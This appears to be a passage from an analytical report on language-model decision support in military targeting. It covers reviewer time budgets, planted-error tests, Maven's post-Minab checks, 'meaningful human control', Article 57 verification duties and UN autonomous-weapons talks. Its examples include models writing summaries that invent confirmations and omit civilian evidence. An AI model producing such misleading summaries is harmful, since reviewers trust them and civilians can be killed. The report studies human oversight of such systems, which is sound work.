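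Planted nominations are also dangerous in a live system because someone has to withdraw them before they reach a weapon. Such safeguards can backfire, as in 2003, when a standby order meant to prevent a Patriot missile launch helped cause one. Putting the tests in a separate training queue would remove that danger, but reviewers would then know which files were tests.

Rotation addresses fatigue and habit, but moving analysts between regions every month would lose their local knowledge. An analyst who has followed one port for six years may be the only person who remembers a particular boatbuilder there. Switching tasks every hour within a shift loses less of this knowledge. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on vigilance supports short turns, though it concerns watching a nearly unchanging display, which people tire of sooner than reading.

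Process accountability judges reviewers on whether they opened the evidence and gave a reason, regardless of how the strike turned out. This keeps luck from determining who is punished or rewarded. However, Goddard's review found mixed results for holding people accountable for their decisions, and reviewers can satisfy a rule about opening files by clicking on them without reading them. Reviewers could also write a sentence naming the report most likely to change the decision, which would be harder to fake and would take about a minute.

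Training alone has a poor record as a safeguard. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a course on language models, but planted errors still lowered their scores. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which forcing functions at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching people about their biases beforehand.

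More specific training may work better. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* recommends lessons on common AI failures and on cases where a radiologist and the software disagreed. An hour a week studying faulty summaries would take the 20 reviewers little more than 1 percent of their time. CSET wants operators involved in lethal operations to pass exams for official qualifications, and their units to be certified regularly. Patriot crews passed tests too, so the exams need to include wrong output. Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was keeping users of its AI tools sharp or monitoring how the tools affected them. A former senior military official told Defense One that the rush to deploy the models might be why.

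### Logs and incident records

A log lets someone find an error and look for others like it, but only after the strike. Software can save what each reviewer saw and opened while taking almost none of the reviewer's time, but reading those records is slow. Auditors need eight hours a day to reread the full files of ten randomly chosen approvals. They should include strikes that nobody has complained about, because otherwise they will study only the mistakes that became public.

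Logs also have to cover the reviews before the last approval. An official told CNN that the Minab inquiry took longer because the failures went back years and involved several layers, according to Egypt Independent's version of the story. A record of who approved the target in February would not show why several earlier reviews had left the database entry uncorrected.

Recording an error helps reviewers find others like it. After the "payment" mistranslation, the most valuable next step would have been to search every other translated call for the same word. Reviewers can do this only if someone records each mistake where they can find it, even if it was caught in time. CSET recommends documenting both flaws in AI systems and mistakes by their users, as the armed services already do with accidents. Under its proposal, a responsible-AI officer in each unit would keep these records, pass on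 new information about the software, and report incidents to a higher authority.

The proposal adds only one officer's shift, or 5 percent, to the 240 hours. It rests mostly on an analogy with accident reporting, which works when people can report their own mistakes without ruining their careers. An officer who works for the commander who wants more targets may hear about few mistakes.

### What changed after Minab

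Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike on the school, The Yeshiva World reports, citing Bloomberg. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more open-source data about civilian activity near targets and tightened the procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before commanders authorize a strike.

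All three changes fit the known facts of Minab, but each has gaps. A rented shed or a family home may have no public listing, so finding nothing online is weak evidence about who is inside. An enemy can also register a clinic that doesn't exist. A new image shows walls and vehicles but not people indoors, such as apprentices asleep in a loft.

The refresh rule is not entirely new, since officers were already supposed to update old target data with newer imagery. The platform staff used to develop targets already contained the warnings that commanders bypassed, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Better flags would not have changed that decision unless they were also harder to ignore.

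If Maven flags 300 of the 1,000 nominations and staff need 30 minutes to resolve each flag, they use 150 of their 240 hours, leaving 7.7 minutes for each of the other 700 nominations. A commander who wants the list by morning therefore has a strong reason to approve flagged nominations without resolving the flags. One solution is to block each flagged nomination until someone attaches newer evidence or an officer signs a reason for going ahead without it. That would delay some valid strikes, and it would be a bad rule for a missile launcher that is about to move, but strikes on buildings are rarely as urgent.

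A model that checks intelligence can reduce over-reliance on old database labels, but people may start to assume that somebody has verified any nomination without a flag. Some staff reportedly made this mistake about Minab before Maven had these functions. Now that it has them, the assumption is more reasonable and probably harder to dislodge.

Suppose the checker flags a share d of the wrong nominations, and reviewers reject 90 percent of those. Among the wrong ones without a flag, reviewers still catch a share u. Together they catch

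0.9d + (1 − d)u

Without the checker, reviewers caught 15 of the 50 wrong nominations, or 30 percent. If the checker flags 60 percent of the wrong nominations and reviewers relax, catching only 10 percent of those it misses, they catch 29 in total. Even if they stop examining unflagged nominations, they catch 27. But if the checker flags only 20 percent, perhaps because its developers never saw errors of that kind, and reviewers again catch 10 percent of those it misses, they catch 13, two fewer than without the checker.

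The new functions probably help with stale records, which software can detect by date, but create a risk with errors that leave no such trace. The screen could limit that risk by listing the checks that Maven ran and those it couldn't run. A note such as "Image from February 3; no public listing found; occupants unknown" would be less likely to falsely reassure a reviewer than the mere absence of a warning.

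Maven also can't correct the military's authoritative databases, according to The Yeshiva World. If an analyst rejects a target because its label is wrong, the same label may put the building on a later target list unless somebody corrects the original record.

### Who is left to check

Target reviewers check whether a compound holds missiles. Specialists in civilian harm are valuable second readers because they ask who would die in a strike on it, so they look at different evidence and are less likely to miss the same things as the target reviewers.

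The United States has cut these staff. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a 2022 Pentagon strategy that called for real-time mapping of where civilians were, and closer analysis of the risks to them, before an attack. The Trump administration ended the program in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the program's policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year, though this is their opinion and can't be tested.

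Before the cuts, Central Command's ten-person civilian harm team could have spent 7.2 minutes on each of 1,000 nominations in a 12-hour shift. The one person who reportedly remained could spend 43 seconds on each, and in practice would review a few and leave the rest.

The Pentagon also has too few people to oversee the software. In 2022 it made one office responsible for overseeing responsible use of AI. By February 2026, the month the war began, that office had filled three of its ten positions, according to a Government Accountability Office finding reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). A Royal Australian Air Force briefing note cites experts who warn that the Pentagon lacks the workforce and testing facilities to verify fast-changing AI systems independently. CSET's work on military planning proposes funding data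 and evaluation teams at the major commands. These teams could supply some of that expertise and take incident reports from units' responsible-AI officers, who might otherwise have nobody to send them to.

### Dividing up 240 hours

A headquarters with 20 reviewers and 1,000 nominations cannot use every procedure on every file. The table shows an example of how it could divide a day of review time.

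| Procedure | Nominations | Minutes each | Hours | Error it is most likely to catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a first judgment from a photograph and selected reports, then check the summary's main claims | 1,000 | 7 | 117 | Invented content, dropped caveats |
| Full reading by someone who has not seen the summary | 80 | 48 | 64 | Omitted reports, shared sources |
| Fresh translation from the recording | 100 | 10 | 17 | Mistranslation |
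| Planted errors | 20 | 7 | 2 | Declining vigilance |
| Audit of past approvals | 10 | 48 | 8 | Repeated mistakes |

This takes 208 hours and leaves each reviewer about an hour and a half for meals, handovers and phone calls. Reviewers should fully read the nominations that put the most people at risk, but the estimate of that risk may come from a faulty summary, so some of the 80 should be chosen at random. The other 920 nominations would go forward even though no one on the shift had read the whole file.

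The commander can also shorten the list. With 250 nominations, the same 20 people could read every file in full and each have two hours left.

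## What meaningful human control requires when the human reads a summary

A commander who approves those 920 nominations will have read a page or less about each, and nobody on the shift will have read the whole file. Since 2013, campaigners, philosophers and governments have argued about how much a person must know and be able to do before such an approval counts as control. Most of them were thinking of weapons that choose their own targets, so their definitions must be adapted to fit an officer who reads a summary.

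### Four definitions

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group whose *Killer Robots* (2013) set three requirements for every individual attack. The operator and planners need information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects, and the reason for proposing the target. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

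A commander who relied on the faulty summary of the port compound would meet the requirement to act and could be held accountable afterwards, but would lack the required information, because "multiple sources confirm" is a false account of why the compound is on the list.

The group later explained that its demand rests on two premises. One is that a machine shouldn't apply force without any human control. The other is that someone who presses "fire" because a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not in control in any substantive sense. Article 36 (2016) added that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, and that people should be able to intervene in time. It deliberately left "meaningful" open for governments to define.

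Others soon dropped the words "over individual attacks". *Considering How Meaningful Human Control Might Move the Discussion Forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warned that without them people might mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. The difference is large for decision support, because a headquarters can have full control over Maven, with the power to configure it or switch it off, while nobody there knows why a certain shed is on that night's target list.

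*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most developed philosophical account. It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper derives two conditions for machines from this theory. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the tracing condition, every outcome must be traceable to at least one person who helped design or operate the system. That person must properly understand what the system can do and the moral stakes of using it, so formal approval alone isn't enough.

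Suppose the commander would call off the strike on learning that six apprentices sleep in the loft. If the summary reads the same with or without the registry note about them, the system doesn't respond to a reason that the commander cares about. A headquarters could test tracking by adding a note about resident civilians to 100 old files, rerunning the summaries and counting how many change.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) ties control to what users can foresee. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC supports a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and would allow autonomous weapons to be used only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Other objects become targets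 only through their use, which can change. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians.

The north shed is this kind of object, because it is a lawful target only while it has some military use. The ICRC's rule would bar autonomous weapons from attacking it. A commander reading a summary could still approve the same strike, even though a person relying on an old file could miss a change of use just as easily as a weapon could.

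American policy refers to judgment instead of control. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang writes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. A person can exercise judgment once, by deciding to launch a weapon, and have no control over it afterwards. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists the American wording alongside Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Whoever applies any of the three has to work out what is appropriate.

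### Why rules on autonomous weapons may not reach decision support

*Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) is a draft by the governmental experts who negotiate on lethal autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva. It covers only weapons that can find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator". Officers approve the targets that Maven helps prepare, so the draft does not cover Maven, even if each approval takes only a few seconds.

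The American definitions have a similar limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that they depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. If an operator selects the target, a missile that hits only that target counts as semi-autonomous at most. The category is the same whether the operator studied the target for a month or read three sentences about it.

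This division of the problem is older than language models. Article 36 quotes a 2011 British doctrine note about an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. According to the note, an attack authorized by the supervisor would be no different from an attack by a manned aircraft, provided the supervisor believed it was lawful "based on the information available". The note raised a difficulty only with letting the aircraft fire by itself. But the information available to the supervisor was whatever the aircraft had reported.

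CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. That could subject targeting software to the testing and review that weapons receive. The drawback is that the proposal could also cover translation programs and digital maps, which are part of the process that leads to a strike. A workable rule might cover only software whose output names, ranks or describes a possible target. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing categories instead, though it doubts that they fit platforms that use AI in new ways.

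The gap is in special rules, such as those on testing, operator training and automation bias. The general law of armed conflict applies whatever technology an armed force uses, so a person's approval does not make it lawful to bomb a boatyard that has no military use.

### An argument that approval is not control

Article 36's remark about the "fire" button suggests a broader argument against what happens in a busy headquarters:

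1. To control a strike, the approving commander has to grasp the reasons for and against it.
2. A summary gives only some of those reasons, and a model selected them.
3. The commander can't check that selection before the decision is due.
4. Therefore, approving a strike on the strength of a summary is not control.

Nobody understands every reason for or against a strike, so the demand for understanding has to be a demand to understand the reasons that could change the decision. For the port compound, those include what is in the shed, how good the evidence is, who sleeps there and whether the strike can wait. This demand is close to Article 36's information requirement, and it is hard to reject because a commander who has never heard of the apprentices has not decided to risk their lives.

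Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition applies to a system, so a headquarters might respond to the right reasons even if its commander knew few of them. Their tracing condition, however, requires a person who understood. In the past that was usually the analyst who had read the reports. If a model reads the reports, and the analyst, the reviewer and the commander all read its summary instead, there may be no such person, however many people sign.

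Distrusting software doesn't give a reviewer the missing understanding. The Israeli personnel who were warier of a machine's proposals than of a human officer's might reject more strikes, but a reviewer who rejects a nomination only because software produced it knows no more about the shed than one who accepts it.

The best-known reply is that the premise about selection is true of every summary, including the staff summaries that commanders have long relied on. If relying on summaries ruled out control, hardly any general would ever have had it.

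The reply is a strong one, but it doesn't show that the old practice was safe. The captain of the Vincennes acted on spoken reports that were wrong. The reply also doesn't account for what a commander could get from a staff officer besides the summary. The officer had normally read the reports, so she could tell the commander where a claim came from. After a year of working with her, the commander knew whether she tended to exaggerate. She was also accountable for what she left out, which gave her a reason to mention the apprentices.

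A model can partly make up for this. It can search 300 reports at any hour for anything that contradicts the nomination, and engineers can measure its record over thousands of files. But that record becomes much less useful when somebody replaces the model, as the Pentagon did with Claude in Maven. A headquarters can remove most of the difference by keeping one analyst on each file who has read it and can answer questions, but this requires much of the labor the software was supposed to save.

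The argument therefore depends mainly on whether the commander can check the selection in time. Someone who approves 1,000 strikes in a 12-hour day has 43 seconds for each, but reading a file of 40 reports takes 48 minutes, so checking is impossible at that pace. A commander considering one planned strike on a building can usually check, because the decision can wait an hour. Commanders also help set the pace, so many who say they had no time to check had some power to allow more time.

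Checking can be indirect, too. A commander who can't examine this summary could still have good grounds for trusting it, if auditors had compared many earlier ones with their files. Suppose they read n randomly chosen files and find no summary that left out something decisive. With 95 percent confidence, the true rate p of such omissions is then no higher than the value that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

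which is roughly 3/n. After 100 clean files the limit is 3 percent, which would still allow 30 bad summaries among 1,000 nominations. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean files. That is 2,400 hours of reading, or ten full days for all 20 reviewers. An armed force could afford this over a year of peace, but the result would say little about a new enemy or a new model.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is too strong, because control comes in degrees. A commander who can't check the summary may still be able to delay the strike, choose a smaller bomb or ask for a photograph. Someone who approves the strike knowing that nobody has checked the selection has still controlled the decision to take that risk, and can fairly be blamed for it.

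If nobody in the chain has read the evidence, and nobody has good figures on how often the summaries omit something decisive, the commander's approval determines whether the strike happens and gives it legal authority, but adds almost no judgment about the target.

### The duty to verify a target

The law of armed conflict deals with the same problem by imposing duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, they must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and take feasible precautions when choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimize harm to civilians. They must not launch an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must cancel or suspend one if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military.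 The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but lawyers widely regard these core duties as binding on all states by custom.

Article 36 argues that these duties fall on humans because machines don't apply legal rules. A machine carries out a process, which a commander has to take into account when judging whether an attack is lawful. On this reading, "the model verified it" is never a complete answer, although a commander may use a model's output as evidence.

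"Feasible" usually means practicable in the circumstances, taking both military and humanitarian considerations into account. Searching the port folder for "north shed" takes a minute, so it seems clearly feasible. Taking a new photograph is feasible if the strike can wait for it. Better software also raises the standard, because a commander whose model can look for evidence against a nomination in seconds has a weaker excuse for not using it that way.

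Time pressure is the harder issue. A command that demands 1,000 strikes in a day leaves its staff too little time for checks that would otherwise be feasible. Whether the command can defend itself by citing a shortage of time that it created is debatable. That defense is more convincing for a strike on a launcher that is about to fire than for one on a building that will still be there days later.

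Lawyers generally judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. This commander read in the summary that there were no reports of civilians, but the registry note was in the same folder. The commander could say that nobody had mentioned the note, and a critic could answer that the headquarters had it and owned software for finding it. A court would probably not convict the commander of a war crime for an honest mistake like this, because most war crimes require intent or recklessness. The state could still have failed in its duty to verify.

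The legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo examine decision support across the whole joint targeting cycle, from setting objectives to assessing damage, rather than focusing on the final approval. This fits Article 57, which binds those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it. The analyst who asked only for evidence of missiles had arguably begun to plan an attack without trying to verify the target. The best opportunity to find the boatbuilder had passed before the commander saw the page.

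### Who takes the blame

The UN draft's principle that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" does not specify which person is responsible. The easiest person to identify is the one whose name is on the approval.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the cases she studied, including the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, the nearest human operators took the blame, which protected the reputation of a system they only partly controlled. The proposal to reprimand the Patriot tactical director resembles these cases in some ways.

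A rule that a human must approve every strike can make this worse. If the approving officer has 43 seconds and a one-paragraph summary, the rule does little to protect the people in the targeted building, but it guarantees that someone can be punished for the strike. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people legally responsible without the relevant knowledge, capacity and opportunity may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

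Article 36 wants accountability to extend to the wider system that produces and maintains the technology and supplies the information. In the port case, that could include the analyst who asked a leading question, the official who set a length limit that cut out the old note, and the senior officers who set the pace. But when responsibility is spread this widely, each of them can blame the others. A reasonable division is to hold people responsible for what they could have changed. The commander could not have known about the boatbuilder from the summary, but could have asked who uses the shed, or refused to approve targets faster than anybody could check them.

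### When every target is lawful

Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argue that decision support would remove an important limit on destruction even if every nomination were correct, every summary complete and every approval well informed.

Their argument starts from the fact that the law permits some attacks but doesn't require anyone to attack every lawful target. Armed forces have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they couldn't find and strike everything they were allowed to. Software that finds targets much faster removes that limit on capacity, so armed forces can come closer to attacking everything the law permits. Shereshevsky finds this especially troubling where the two sides are so hostile that moral restraint is weak.

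Proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm, doesn't limit total civilian deaths, because commanders apply it one attack at a time. In Shereshevsky's hypothetical example, software finds as many lawful targets in two days as people find in a year. If an armed force struck them all, and each strike killed one civilian without being disproportionate, the rate of civilian deaths would rise more than 180-fold. This could happen even with perfect human control over individual attacks, the kind of control Article 36 asked for.

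Shereshevsky and Shany explore one remedy, a stricter rule for strikes that use decision support. The law could presume a strike illegal if expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed number, or could allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high-value" is hard to define, and that the rule might encourage the defending side to place more of its forces among civilians. A fixed number could also become an allowance, as the reported limit for strikes on junior militants in Gaza seems to have done.

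Shereshevsky acknowledges that his argument is theoretical. In a bitter urban war, armed forces without the software might still strike every target their staff could find. They would presumably find fewer targets, but it is unknown how much less they would destroy. A faster campaign could also save lives by ending the war sooner, though nothing in the argument suggests that the extra targets would be the ones that matter for ending it.

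### Where the rules stand

In their December 2025 draft, the UN experts asked states to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", and to provide understandable interfaces and training in what the systems can and can't do. These measures applied only to lethal autonomous weapons, so they would not have covered a summary read by an approving officer.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. Their chair, Robert in den Bosch, called the result "monumental" at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, and listed measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. Austria's delegate complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute.

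A United Nations transcript shows that one delegation backed the draft's provisions on automation bias, reliability, predictability and traceability during the negotiations. The final report does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, according to Human Rights Watch, which blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text (*UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). Only weeks before, the ICRC had called the requirements for these qualities essential. Their loss also matters for targeting software, because they would have been a natural model for rules on it. A reviewer needs to trace a sentence back to a source report whether or not a weapon is autonomous.

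The experts also changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. In another transcript, Turkey said for the record that the report should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control of a weapon in every phase of its use.

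On November 21, a conference of the treaty's member states in Geneva gave the experts two more years. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the experts are to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting formal negotiations, but the treaty's members decide by consensus, so any one of them could block the proposal. Even a binding accord would probably not cover decision support if it kept the current definition.

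The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched and dozens of countries have endorsed, applies more widely, to military AI in general. It calls for training the people who use these systems or approve their use, so that they understand the systems' limits and are less prone to automation bias. It therefore covers the officer who reads the summary. But it isn't legally binding, and training alone has a weak record of reducing that bias.

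CSIS reports that a US presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The deadline passed on September 3, and the Pentagon appears not to have published a revised version by early December. The 2023 wording, which does not define "appropriate levels", so far seems to remain in force.

Congress may add detail. According to Liang, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill would require systems that people can supervise and stop, records of the data and logic used to select targets, and a central collection of failures and near misses. Those records would help investigators trace a bad strike if the final law covers targeting software as well as weapons. The draft would also have the Pentagon study whether AI use erodes essential skills. The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. The office that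 would test the systems faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system can use lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement, and defensive systems that have to react immediately would be exempt. The group also wants developers to document known failures before the Pentagon buys their systems.

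A five-second minimum might be enough to stop an obvious mistake on a video feed, but it would be almost useless for a written summary. At 250 words a minute, a person reads about 21 words in five seconds. In the faulty summary of the port compound, they would stop just short of the claim about civilians. A useful minimum for decision support would have to specify what somebody must check, because any amount of time can pass without anyone opening a source report.

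Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was also about autonomous weapons. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, Liang reports. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. A federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its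 models was a security risk.

The Pentagon reasonably worried that a supplier could limit a tool in the middle of a war. Anthropic's worry was also reasonable, because "any lawful use" offers little protection where no law sets a specific standard. But neither of Anthropic's two limits covered summarizing intelligence for strikes that a person approves, and Claude was reportedly scanning and summarizing documents for Maven during the dispute.
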